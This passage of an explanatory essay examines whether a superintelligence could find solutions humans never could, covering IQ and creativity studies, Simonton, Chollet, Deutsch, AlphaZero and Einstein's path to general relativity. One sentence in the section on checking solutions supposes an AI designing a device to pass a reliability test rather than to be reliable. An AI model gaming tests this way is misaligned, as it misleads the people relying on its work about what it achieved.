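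Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, argue that claims that extra ability stops mattering above some threshold come from badly designed studies. They say a fair test needs an exam hard enough to separate the top 1%, a large sample, rare achievements as outcomes, and enough years for people to develop expertise. They also report that among 320 people who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in maths or verbal reasoning by age 13, about 15% later had a patent, compared with roughly 1% of the general population. In a similar group of 259 from Duke University's talent search, the figure was 9%.

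These results are compatible with the tiny correlations in the general population. A group in the top 1 in 10,000 could have fifteen times as many patents per person as everyone else and barely affect a population-wide correlation, because the group is so small. Most people never try to patent anything, whatever their IQ, which also keeps the correlation low.

Patents and papers are imperfect measures of creativity, since a dull paper counts as much as a brilliant one. A high score at 13 can also give a child access to special courses, mentors and better universities. Lubinski and Benbow say the pattern remains after allowing for the quality of the university, but the studies are observational, so other differences between the children could explain part of it. The studies are strong evidence that more ability predicts more output even near the top, but weaker evidence that the extra ability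 caused all of the extra output.

Different abilities also lead to different kinds of creative work. In a group of 563 gifted adolescents, maths and verbal scores explained 10.5% of the variation in the type of creative work, such as patents or humanities publications, that they had produced by age 48. Adding a test of spatial ability, which measures how well someone can picture and rotate shapes, raised this to 18%. An overall IQ score would not have captured much of that information.

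### Ability is not enough

*Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?* (McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow, 2020) followed 714 people, nearly all of them very able, who were surveyed in 1992 as first- and second-year graduate students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) at leading American universities. About 25 years later, the researchers looked at who had become a STEM leader, meaning a full professor at a top research university, a chief executive or a senior figure in government.

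The review *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* reports that the leaders had differed from the others early on in their interests, values and personality as well as their abilities. They were also more focused on work and worked longer hours. The study is better evidence about scientific careers than about creativity itself, because someone can hold a leadership post without inventing anything.

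An earlier study suggests that interest and persistence can make up for differences in childhood test scores. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) compared 380 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 before age 13 with 586 STEM graduate students at top-ranked departments. By their mid-30s, the two groups had been about equally successful. The graduate students were also an unusual group, but they had been selected for wanting to do science and getting into an excellent department, not for a very high childhood test score.

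Some of the human limits in these studies would not apply to a machine, because its developers can choose its subject and run it all night. But a machine that can work long hours may still give up on a promising idea too early. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on unpublished machine-learning questions abandoned promising ideas while they still had time and money left.

### More attempts, more successes

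The American psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed an account of creativity that puts less weight on the quality of any single idea. He built on Donald Campbell's 1960 proposal that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention, rather like evolution. People generate many combinations of ideas and keep only a few. "Blind" here means that the creator cannot reliably tell in advance which combinations will succeed, not that the combinations are random.

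If that is right, the most successful creators should also have many failures. Simonton calls the relationship between the two the equal-odds rule:

expected successes = ρ × attempts

where ρ is the average share of attempts that succeed. A scientist who publishes twice as many papers should have about twice as many important ones, and the proportion of important papers should not rise or fall systematically over a career. Thomas Edison fits the picture well. He held 1,093 American patents, and most people could name only two or three of the inventions.

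Simonton's 1997 career model adds the time it takes to turn an idea into a finished product. Output t years into a career is proportional to e^(−at) − e^(−bt), where a is the rate at which someone turns their creative potential into ideas and b is the rate at which they work those ideas out. With his typical values of 0.04 and 0.05 per year, output peaks after about 22 years. In this model, the output of a machine that could work out ideas in hours would peak much sooner.

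The strict version of the equal-odds rule is probably wrong about differences between people. Roberta Sinatra, Albert-László Barabási and colleagues analysed the careers of thousands of scientists in a 2016 paper in *Science*. A scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between, much as Simonton would expect. But some scientists' papers consistently had more impact than others'. The researchers modelled a paper's impact as luck multiplied by a personal factor, Q, that stays roughly constant. This suggests that a scientist can have more successes by making more attempts or by having a higher Q, and intelligence might help with either.

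The first route is unusually easy for machines. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 98% for 4,000 attempts. But when Si and colleagues asked their system for 4,000 research ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 18%.

Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues tested the effect of repeated attempts in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). They gave a language model a set of real software problems and checked its answers with automatic tests. It solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. With that many attempts, this mediocre model beat the best single-attempt result at the time, which was 43%. When no automatic test was available and the system had to choose among its own answers, the benefit of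 more attempts levelled off after a few hundred.

Simonton's account is therefore more encouraging for machine mathematics than for machine chemistry. A proof checker can quickly reject a million bad attempts, but a laboratory that could test only 50 compounds would need someone to choose the right 50. Better judgement before the test makes the variation less blind, so intelligence can partly make up for having fewer attempts when each one takes a lot of time or money.

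### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, made the best-known argument against extrapolating from intelligence to achievement. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he argues that intelligence depends on its situation. A brain develops with a body, an environment and a culture, and is good at the problems they present. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not do very well. A child who grew up without human contact would not reinvent science, because most of what we call human intelligence is stored outside any one brain, in language, books and tools.

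Chollet reasons that if individual brainpower were the main constraint on achievement, people with exceptional IQs should have exceptional lives. He estimated that about 50,000 people alive had an IQ of 170 or more and asked how many would solve a problem even a tenth as important as the structure of DNA. James Watson, who helped discover that structure, reportedly had an IQ of 124, and the physicist Richard Feynman one of 126. Many mediocre scientists score as high. Chollet concludes that a breakthrough requires enough ability, an important problem and the right timing.

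He cites the psychologist Lewis Terman's long study of gifted Californian children, which began in the 1920s, noting that many participants ended up in ordinary jobs. He could also have mentioned that Terman's test turned away two boys, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who went on to win Nobel prizes in physics.

These examples show that IQ is a poor way to pick out individual geniuses. They are weaker evidence on whether intelligence matters, because Chollet doesn't allow for the size of each group. Roughly 650 million people have IQs between 120 and 140, about 13,000 times his estimate of the number with IQs of 170 and above. If someone in the higher group were a thousand times as likely to make a discovery like Watson's, the lower group would still make more than 90% of such discoveries. Feynman's score is also a questionable measure of his ability, since it came from a school test and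 he was among the top five in America's leading university mathematics competition in 1939.

The studies of the top 1% partly support Chollet. Most people even in the top 1 in 10,000 had no patent. But this group had far more patents than other people, which his argument gives little reason to expect.

Yudkowsky replied in December 2017, accepting that a mind needs an environment to learn from but denying that this keeps it close to the human level. Human brains evolved for life on the savannah, and people used them to reach the Moon. Chimpanzees share much of our evolutionary history and have not done anything comparable. Yudkowsky considers the comparison between species the relevant one for superintelligence, because the differences between people are tiny on the scale of possible minds.

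An experiment from 1931 supports part of this. Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son for nine months. She learned to use a spoon and obey simple commands, but growing up in a human environment was not enough for her to learn to speak.

Chollet can reasonably answer, though, that people had roughly modern brains for tens of thousands of years before they had writing, let alone rockets, so a better brain was not enough either. The jump from chimpanzees to humans shows that a change in cognition can have huge effects once culture has had time to build on it, but we can't infer from it how large the next jump would be or how quickly it would produce results. A machine would at least start with all of written human culture, which the first humans lacked.

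### Why IQ cannot predict a superintelligence

Extending the slope from the human studies upwards gives a meaningless answer, even though the arithmetic is correct. At r = .25, for example, the slope would put a machine with an IQ of 1,000, which is 60 standard deviations above average in intelligence, 15 standard deviations above average in divergent thinking.

IQ is based on rank. Testers give the same questions to a large sample of people, put the results in order and convert them to a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 130 means that someone did better than about 98% of people. The highest-ranking person out of eight billion would have an IQ of about 195. A machine that did better than everyone would be beyond the scale, and its rank would not show whether it was slightly or vastly better.

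IQ also has no unit like the metre. Its points are equally spaced by convention, and nobody knows whether going from 100 to 120 involves the same increase in any underlying ability as going from 140 to 160. This complicates the debate about thresholds, because stretching the top of the scale would make a straight-line relationship between IQ and creative output flatten. Stretching would not change the order of the scores, though. In the best studies, people who scored higher tended to produce more, and the trend continued to the top of the test.

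The human data also come from people with very similar brains. Someone who is good at one kind of reasoning tends to be good at others, which is why a single IQ score is useful. Machines may not follow this pattern. A model could be far better than human mathematicians at finding proofs and still be poor at judging which experiments are worth doing.

### Do larger and newer models have better ideas?

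In one way, this question is easier to study in machines than in people, because developers know how many parameters (adjustable numbers) a model has and how much computing went into training it. Researchers can therefore compare creativity across models of different sizes, or at least across successive versions. So far, larger and newer models have shown surprisingly little gain in creativity.

In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models Peaked?* (2025), Jennifer Haase, Paul Hanel and Sebastian Pokutta gave 14 models two standard creativity tests, the Alternate Uses Task and a task that asks for words as unrelated in meaning as possible. They found no evidence that models had become more creative over the previous 18 to 24 months, although scores on reasoning tests rose sharply in that period. Every model beat the average person at alternate uses, but only 0.28% of the machine answers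 reached the level of the top 10% of human answers. The same model could do well on one attempt and badly on the next.

A much larger study by Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues (2026), *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, had a similar result. It compared several models with 100,000 people on the unrelated-words test. The best model beat the human average, but the more creative half of the people scored higher on average than every model. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, did worse than the original.

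Proposing scientific ideas may be a fairer test of creativity than listing uses for a shoe. For *LiveIdeaBench*, Kai Ruan and colleagues asked more than 40 models for research ideas, giving them one scientific keyword at a time. Scores on general ability tests predicted the results poorly. QwQ-32B-preview, a fairly small model, did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored much higher on general tests. However, other language models judged the ideas, and AI judges had agreed poorly with human experts in the earlier Stanford study of research ideas.

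Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models for *NoveltyBench* by asking the same open question repeatedly and counting the meaningfully different answers. Larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones from the same family. One possible reason is that a stronger model puts more probability on a single best answer and so keeps giving it. That would be useful in an exam, but in Simonton's terms it raises the quality of each attempt while reducing the number of different attempts.

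All of these tests used models that are now at least a year old, and none required that an idea work in practice. The tests are also better at measuring creativity in people than in machines. Listing many uses for a shoe in two minutes is hard for a person but trivial for a computer, and a model may have read thousands of answers to the same question during training.

Newer models seem better at finding things that a person can check. Anthropic's most capable models nearly always identified the odd repeats when the viral DNA from its enzyme search was in the prompt. But Anthropic already knew those sequences contained something worth finding, and choosing where to look had been the harder part of the original search.

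## Could a superintelligence find solutions that humans never could?

A solution can be beyond human reach in several ways. It may simply be undiscovered, as the Navier–Stokes blow-up was until September 2026. It may be unfindable in practice, meaning people could understand and use it but would not find it in any realistic amount of time. Or it may be incomprehensible, meaning people could not understand it even if somebody explained it patiently.

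For most practical purposes, it would be enough for a superintelligence to find solutions that humans could understand but would never find themselves. If a machine gave engineers the plans for an engine that no human team would have thought of in a thousand years, they could still build it and learn how it worked. Solutions that humans couldn't understand are more worrying, because people would have to use them on trust. They are also harder to argue about, since nobody can give a clear example of an idea that humans can't understand.

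### The argument from other animals

The usual argument that some ideas are beyond human understanding is an analogy with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee can't learn calculus, however good its tutor is. Humans are also primates with brains of limited size, so there may be ideas that we can't learn either.

The British philosopher Colin McGinn made a version of this argument in a 1989 paper on the mind–body problem. In his terms, a type of mind is cognitively closed to a theory if it can't form the concepts needed to understand it. A monkey may grasp things that are closed to a rat, and a human may grasp things that are closed to a monkey. McGinn thinks that free will, the nature of the self, and the relation between mind and body have ordinary scientific explanations that humans can't reach.

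The astrophysicist Martin Rees describes a similar hunch about science in Confluence's *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*. He suspects that people will never fully understand very complex systems such as their own brains. He also thinks physicists might never understand the deepest structure of space and time, because "the mathematics is just too hard". That could mean that people can't find the right theory in practice or that they can't understand it, and Rees's hunch covers both.

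*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes the argument using computer science. A machine with a small fixed memory can't check whether the brackets match in an arbitrarily long expression, because it can't store a large enough count of the open ones. A machine with expandable memory can do this easily. The paper argues that humans are in practice much more limited than an ideal computer, so a superintelligence could compute things that humans could not even recognise. But the example also suggests a remedy, because the simpler machine could do the task if it had paper to write on.

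Other philosophers have objected that the comparison with animals is misleading. A monkey doesn't understand what an electron is, but it doesn't understand the question either, whereas people can at least ask how brains produce minds. This objection weakens McGinn's examples but not the general worry, since people would never notice a question they couldn't ask.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017) make a better objection in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*. They argue that people can represent an answer correctly even if they don't find it intuitive. In quantum mechanics, for example, nobody can really picture a particle that has no definite position, but physicists can write down the equations, predict what the particle will do and build lasers.

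*The end of science?*, which also uses quantum mechanics as its main example, distinguishes what a brain can do alone from what it can do with tools such as writing, mathematics and instruments. It calls the belief that some problems are permanently closed to humans far less modest than it appears. That seems right, because the belief implies that no future tool will ever help. The chimpanzee analogy compares brains without tools, and few people could do much calculus without them.

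### Deutsch's universal explainers

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks there are no explanations that humans can't understand. He argues this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), and the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces the main passages.

Deutsch argues that if Rees means speed and memory by the "capacity" of our brains, people can get more of both from computers, just as they have long used pencil and paper. If Rees means something that no extra computing power could provide, then he is claiming that part of the world can't be explained, which Deutsch compares to believing in the supernatural. Deutsch concludes that humans are universal explainers, who can understand anything that can be understood.

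The part about computers rests on a well-established result from the 1930s. Turing described a machine that could run any program, given enough time and memory, and every ordinary computer can do the same. As a speaker in *Deutsch Files II* says, aliens' computers could surpass ours only in speed and memory.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch considered whether other beings might have special brain parts for concepts that humans lack. He argued that such a part would work by receiving and sending signals, so an artificial device could compute the same signals, and surgeons could in principle connect it to a human brain. He also guesses that any true AI would be a universal explainer, so it could differ from us in speed, memory and knowledge, but not in what it could understand.

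### What universality leaves open

Deutsch's argument doesn't rule out solutions that can't be found in practice, because universality is about what a machine can compute with unlimited time and memory. He accepts this limit, and in his interview with Patel he gave the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. He said that people could not solve many such problems within the age of the universe.

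For 20 cities, the number of possible routes is

19! / 2 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁶

A person who checked one route per second without sleeping would need about 1.9 billion years to check every route through 20 cities. But in 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that starts with the best routes through small groups of cities and uses them to find the best routes through larger groups. For 20 cities, this takes about 45 million additions (19 × 18 × 2¹⁷). At one addition per second, the same person would finish in 17 months.

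Held and Karp's improvement came from an idea, not faster hardware. Two machines with the same speed and memory can therefore achieve enormously different results, depending on which methods they use. Deutsch could fairly reply that people found this method and could learn any other, but nobody can calculate from universality how long people would take to find the next one. Even if everything Deutsch says is right, a superintelligence might keep producing methods that people would need ten thousand years to think of.

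Reading a solution can also take too long. In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled an old question about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 for which a² + b² = c². The question was whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. This is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not from 1 to 7,825. There are about 10^2355 ways to colour that many numbers, so the researchers used symmetry and other shortcuts to reduce the problem to just under a trillion cases. A supercomputer checked them in about two days, using 800 processors.

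The resulting proof took up 200 terabytes. At one byte per character and six characters per word, including the space, that is about 33 trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 1.1 million years to read it. A hundred thousand mathematicians could divide it up and finish in 11 years, but they would learn very little, because it consists of an enormous number of trivial steps. Although a child can understand the question, nobody has found a short explanation of why 7,825 is the limit, and nobody knows whether one exists.

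A solution can also be very hard to find but fairly short. One person would need about 3,250 working years to read the Navier–Stokes agents' 130 billion tokens, assuming three-quarters of a word per token, but the finished proof is 166 pages long, according to NPR.

Deutsch's argument is more relevant to whether some solutions are incomprehensible, but it doesn't settle that question either. A person can carry out a computation without understanding it. One reader in the online discussion points out that somebody with unlimited paper and time could work out an astronomically large number step by step and still have no idea what it meant. Deutsch doesn't claim that computing is the same as understanding, but his proof of universality applies only to computing. The claim that humans can understand every explanation needs a separate argument, and his comparison with the supernatural isn't enough.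 An explanation that depended on 10,000 interacting parts, with no way to summarise them, would not be supernatural, but a person might never understand it as a whole.

Brain implants might solve this problem, as Deutsch says, but then it is no longer clear that *we* would understand the explanation. Another reader compares this to growing up. As an adult he can follow how group theory, a branch of abstract algebra, applies to semiconductors, but he could not have explained it to himself at nursery school. An augmented human might be just as unable to explain a solution to the rest of us.

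In one literacy survey, more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Patel also asked Deutsch whether these people could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said that they could, apart from people with brain damage, if they acquired the right culture and wanted to learn it badly enough. That is hard to reconcile with the evidence that childhood test scores predict later scientific work. Even if he is right, an idea could be comprehensible in principle but require so much background and motivation that nobody alive ever understands it.

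*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which is about how people can understand the inner workings of AI models, presents a more cautious version of his view. It defines alien concepts as ones that affect what a model computes but that humans fundamentally can't understand. Its opposing conjecture, called explanatory optimism, is that people could understand any such system if they had enough time, good explanations and tools to help them think. Board games are the best place to look for evidence because they are the clearest case of a field where machines are already far better than people.

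### Move 37

AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016 is the standard example of a machine finding something that humans never could. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, and it estimated the chance that a person would play the move at about 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply.

But odds of 1 in 10,000 suggest that a human could have found the move. By AlphaGo's estimate, about one in 10,000 strong players would have chosen it in the same position. Two games later, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also given about a 1 in 10,000 chance, and he won that game. Commentators also came to understand move 37 during the game, when the stone helped AlphaGo control the centre of the board. The move is therefore good evidence that machines can find ideas humans haven't discovered, but much weaker evidence that they can find ideas humans never could.

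### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched inside the program for concepts that humans lacked and tried to teach them to people.

AlphaZero's neural network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers, z. The researchers assumed that a chess concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, described by another list, v. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives v·z, a measure of how strongly the concept is present in the position.

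To find concepts without deciding in advance what they were, the researchers used AlphaZero's habit of looking ahead. They took a sequence of moves that it preferred and a worse sequence that it had considered and rejected. They then searched for the simplest v that satisfied

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step

where z⁺ comes from the preferred sequence and z⁻ from the rejected one. "Simplest" meant that the entries of v added up to as little as possible, ignoring minus signs, which makes most of them zero. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

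This produced many candidate concepts, most of them useless or already familiar. To test whether each concept could be taught, the researchers trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether that version improved on positions it had not seen. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. They also kept only concepts that were easier to build from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder. Only about 18 in every 1,000 candidates passed both tests.

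Four top grandmasters, all current or former holders of world titles, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Without having the concepts described to them in words, they solved the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
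|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

One of the puzzles illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster put a bishop on the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and only then retreated to e3. The extra move was useful, though it looks like a waste of time, because the pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses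 and sacrificing queens, so the new part was combining them in this position.

Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept because it included only four people. The grandmasters may also have improved partly because they learned to expect strange moves in general. The researchers controlled for this kind of effect when they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, by training it on random positions for comparison, but they had no comparison group of grandmasters.

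The results are still decent evidence against the idea that superhuman knowledge must be incomprehensible. The players began with little of this knowledge and learned some of it from a handful of examples. But the study could not have found an incomprehensible concept, because the researchers discarded any concept they could not teach to another program. A player can also choose the right move without understanding why it is right, and the researchers themselves found the concepts hard to put into words.

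Other studies of chess programs have found both familiar and unfamiliar knowledge. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) detected many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different program that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of its network, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. They call the deeper representations alien, but this means only that they didn't match the human concepts on the list, and nobody has shown that people couldn't learn them.

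### Checking what people could not find

People can often check a solution that they could never have found. In 2020 an international team split the 250-digit number RSA-250 into its two prime factors, which took about 2,700 years of processor time. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors together. Each factor has 125 digits, so doing this by hand takes 125 × 125 = 15,625 single-digit multiplications and many additions, which is perhaps a week of work.

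Proof checkers such as Lean do the same for proofs that nobody has read in full. Testing a device is a cruder check. Engineers can measure an engine's thrust without understanding its design, and doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. If a superintelligence designed a battery that nobody understood, people could still charge and discharge it to find out whether it was better than existing ones.

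Tests like these are less useful when failures are rare. If a device works n times in a row, statisticians can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3/n of the time. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses therefore takes about 30,000 successful tests. That many tests are feasible for a battery, but not for a machine that people will build only once or one that has to run for a century. In those cases, engineers normally rely on understanding how the parts wear out, which they could not do with an incomprehensible design. A test is also less convincing if the AI that designed the device might have aimed to pass the test rather than to make the device reliable.

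*Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related problem with AI systems that predict accurately without explaining anything. Forecasters can compare a weather model's prediction with the next day's weather, but this doesn't tell them whether the model will work in conditions it has never encountered. A theory with explicit assumptions is easier to correct. Astronomers found that Mercury's orbit didn't quite match Newton's predictions, and the mismatch eventually became evidence for Einstein's theory of gravity. When a neural network predicts badly, its developers can retrain it, but they may not learn which assumption was wrong.

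Shalyt and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI systems will develop new mathematics that they can share with each other but can't explain to people. People might then struggle to tell that a discovery had happened. They suggest looking for indirect signs, such as whether the new mathematics makes accurate predictions from a much simpler description. That could work if the discovery predicts something measurable.

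A superintelligence would not help much with the problems on McGinn's list. It might claim to have explained why brain activity produces conscious experience, and people might be unable to follow the explanation. They could test its predictions about brains, but a rival theory might make the same predictions, leaving people no independent way to choose between the two.

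## Can better reasoning replace experiments in physics?

If two theories make the same predictions, neither a superintelligence nor the people checking its work can tell which is true by thinking harder about those predictions. A superintelligence might still need far fewer observations than human physicists do, and people disagree a lot about how few.

### Three frames of a falling apple

The boldest claim comes from a short story, *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008). People on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 notice that stars are changing brightness, one per second, in a pattern of binary digits. The changes stop after about a month and a half and 4,194,304 bits, which form a picture. Physicists spend ten years on it. One group thinks it shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and another thinks it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple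 rules. A second picture rules out the leading automaton theories. After a third, physicists have to make major revisions to their equations for how the objects move, and later pictures look much as expected.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall on a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might consider Newton's theory more likely, but Einstein's would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

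His standard of efficiency is an idealised method called Solomonoff induction. The reasoner considers every theory that a computer could run, gives simpler ones more weight at the start, and updates the weights as data arrive:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−L) × P(data | theory)

Here L is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses the theory, and P is the probability of the reasoner's observations under that theory. On average, one new bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Distinguishing a 1,000-bit theory from its rivals therefore takes roughly 1,000 useful bits. An uncompressed webcam image of 640 by 480 pixels contains more than seven million bits, so a shortage of raw data is not the obstacle.

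Most of those bits may be useless for choosing between theories, though. If two theories give the same probability to everything in the video, the data multiply both weights by the same number, and the ratio between them stays the same. Philosophers call this underdetermination. The available evidence doesn't settle which theory is true, even for the ideal reasoner.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal made this objection in detail in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). According to Newton, all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side in a video don't visibly move closer together. The force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is less than three trillionths of a newton. It would move each apple about a nanometre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured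 this force between lead balls in 1798, but he needed balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

The essay includes a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and invites readers to work out how anyone could deduce relativity from them. Both pictures are computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

This is a good argument against deducing general relativity from an apple, but Yudkowsky claimed only that a superintelligence would think of it. One rival explanation titotal lists is that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Einstein's theory began with the idea that nobody inside such a ship could tell acceleration from gravity. An apple might therefore be enough to get a very good reasoner started, but the reasoner would have no way of finding out that it was right.

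The people in the story also need more than reasoning. They wait decades for more pictures, and later read the aliens' physics papers and trick someone into mixing proteins for them.

### Thinkism

In *Thinkism* (2008), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued against the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he calls "thinkism". He was responding to a scenario in which a new AI works out how to design proteins within hours, emails orders to laboratories and has working nanotechnology a few days later. Kelly countered that most scientific problems need a great deal of new data, and that experiments on living cells can't go faster than the cells do. In physics, he wrote, researchers a thousand times smarter than today's "will know nothing new" without a collider.

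But physicists can learn new things by working out what accepted equations imply, as they did with the gluon formula. They can even discover a new kind of matter this way. In 1928 Paul Dirac wrote down an equation for the electron that obeyed both quantum mechanics and special relativity. It had extra solutions that seemed to describe positively charged particles, although nobody had seen any antimatter. Dirac first guessed that these were protons, and he proposed a new particle only in 1931. Carl Anderson photographed the track of one the following year. Physicists could use the equation to work out where to look, but they needed the photograph to know that the extra solutions described something real.

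Kelly accepts that an AI could speed up science and would ask questions that no human would, so he and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with how quickly a mind could think of the right theory, and Kelly with how anyone could know the theory was right.

### What Einstein had to go on

General relativity is the natural test of both positions because Einstein reached it with so little data. Shalyt and colleagues cite it as a theory built from principles rather than from measurements of Mercury's orbit. They are broadly correct, although Mercury mattered more than they suggest.

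In 1907 Einstein realised that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight. He turned this into the equivalence principle, which says that no experiment inside a small closed room can distinguish gravity from acceleration. A beam of light crossing an accelerating room seems to curve, so gravity must bend light too. In 1911 he calculated that the Sun should shift the apparent position of a star seen right beside it by a little under 0.9 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The correct figure is twice as large because the Sun also curves space, which the equivalence principle alone doesn't include.

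Even the equivalence principle depended on observation. It assumes that all objects fall at the same rate, which people had known since Galileo and which Loránd Eötvös had tested very precisely. Special relativity, Einstein's other starting point for general relativity, grew out of equations that summarised decades of experiments with magnets and wires.

Einstein also had a known anomaly to explain. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly forward around its orbit, mostly because other planets pull on it. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that this pull left 38 arcseconds per century of the movement unexplained, a figure Simon Newcomb later corrected to 43. Le Verrier had already used a similar discrepancy in the orbit of Uranus to predict the existence of Neptune, so he proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Astronomers searched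 for it for decades without finding it. Nobody could have known without observation that an unseen planet explained the anomaly in Uranus's orbit, while the similar one in Mercury's came from an error in Newton's law of gravity.

Einstein hoped to explain Mercury's orbit as early as 1907. With his friend Michele Besso, he tried an early version of his theory on it in 1913 and got 18 arcseconds. He kept the theory for another two years, but he later gave this failure as one of his reasons for abandoning it. The final version, in November 1915, gave

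advance per orbit = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is Newton's gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the long axis of the orbit and e measures how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, and 415 orbits per century make 43. The formula has no adjustable number that Einstein could have tuned to fit.

Einstein's principles led to more than one theory. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström completed a simpler theory of gravity that also satisfied special relativity and the equivalence principle. The two theories predicted different values for two things that astronomers could measure.

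| Theory | Unexplained motion of Mercury (arcseconds per century) | Bending of starlight at the Sun's edge (arcseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Newton | 0 | 0.87, if light has weight |
| Nordström, 1913 | −7 | 0 |
| Einstein, 1913 | 18 | 0.87 |
| Einstein, 1915 | 43 | 1.75 |
| Observed by 1919 | 43 | 1.61 and 1.98 |

The two measurements of starlight come from British expeditions to the island of Príncipe and to Brazil during the solar eclipse of 1919. A second telescope in Brazil gave a value close to Newton's, but the astronomers rejected it because the images were out of focus. Alone, the 1919 results would be a weak basis for a revolution in physics, but radio telescopes have since confirmed Einstein's figure to about one part in 10,000.

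This history gives Yudkowsky's side considerable support. Einstein had nearly all the facts he needed in 1907 and then spent eight years thinking, which a much better reasoner might have done in an afternoon. Later theoretical work strengthens the argument. In the 1960s, Richard Feynman and Steven Weinberg showed that if a massless particle with two units of spin carries gravity, a consistent theory almost inevitably leads to Einstein's equations at low energies. But a particle with no spin leads to a theory like Nordström's, which is also consistent. Reasoning reduced an enormous range of theories to a very short list, but physicists needed the observations of Mercury and starlight to choose from it.

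### A collider 2,600 light years around

Physicists now have a much harder version of this problem. General relativity describes space and time as smooth, with a definite shape, whereas quantum theory gives only probabilities for what a system will do. A theory of quantum gravity would combine them. Its effects should become strong near the Planck energy, which depends on the speed of light c, Newton's constant G and the quantum constant ħ:

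E_P = √(ħc⁵/G) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV

One GeV is roughly the energy in the mass of a proton. The Planck energy is about the energy in a car's full tank of petrol, concentrated in a single particle. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the most powerful particle accelerator yet built, has reached 13,600 GeV per collision. The Planck energy is about 900 trillion times higher. With magnets of the same strength, a ring would have to be about 2,600 light years around to reach it, compared with the LHC's 27 kilometres.

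A simplified example shows what this does to a reasoner. Suppose that two theories make these predictions for how strongly gravity acts between two particles that collide with energy E:

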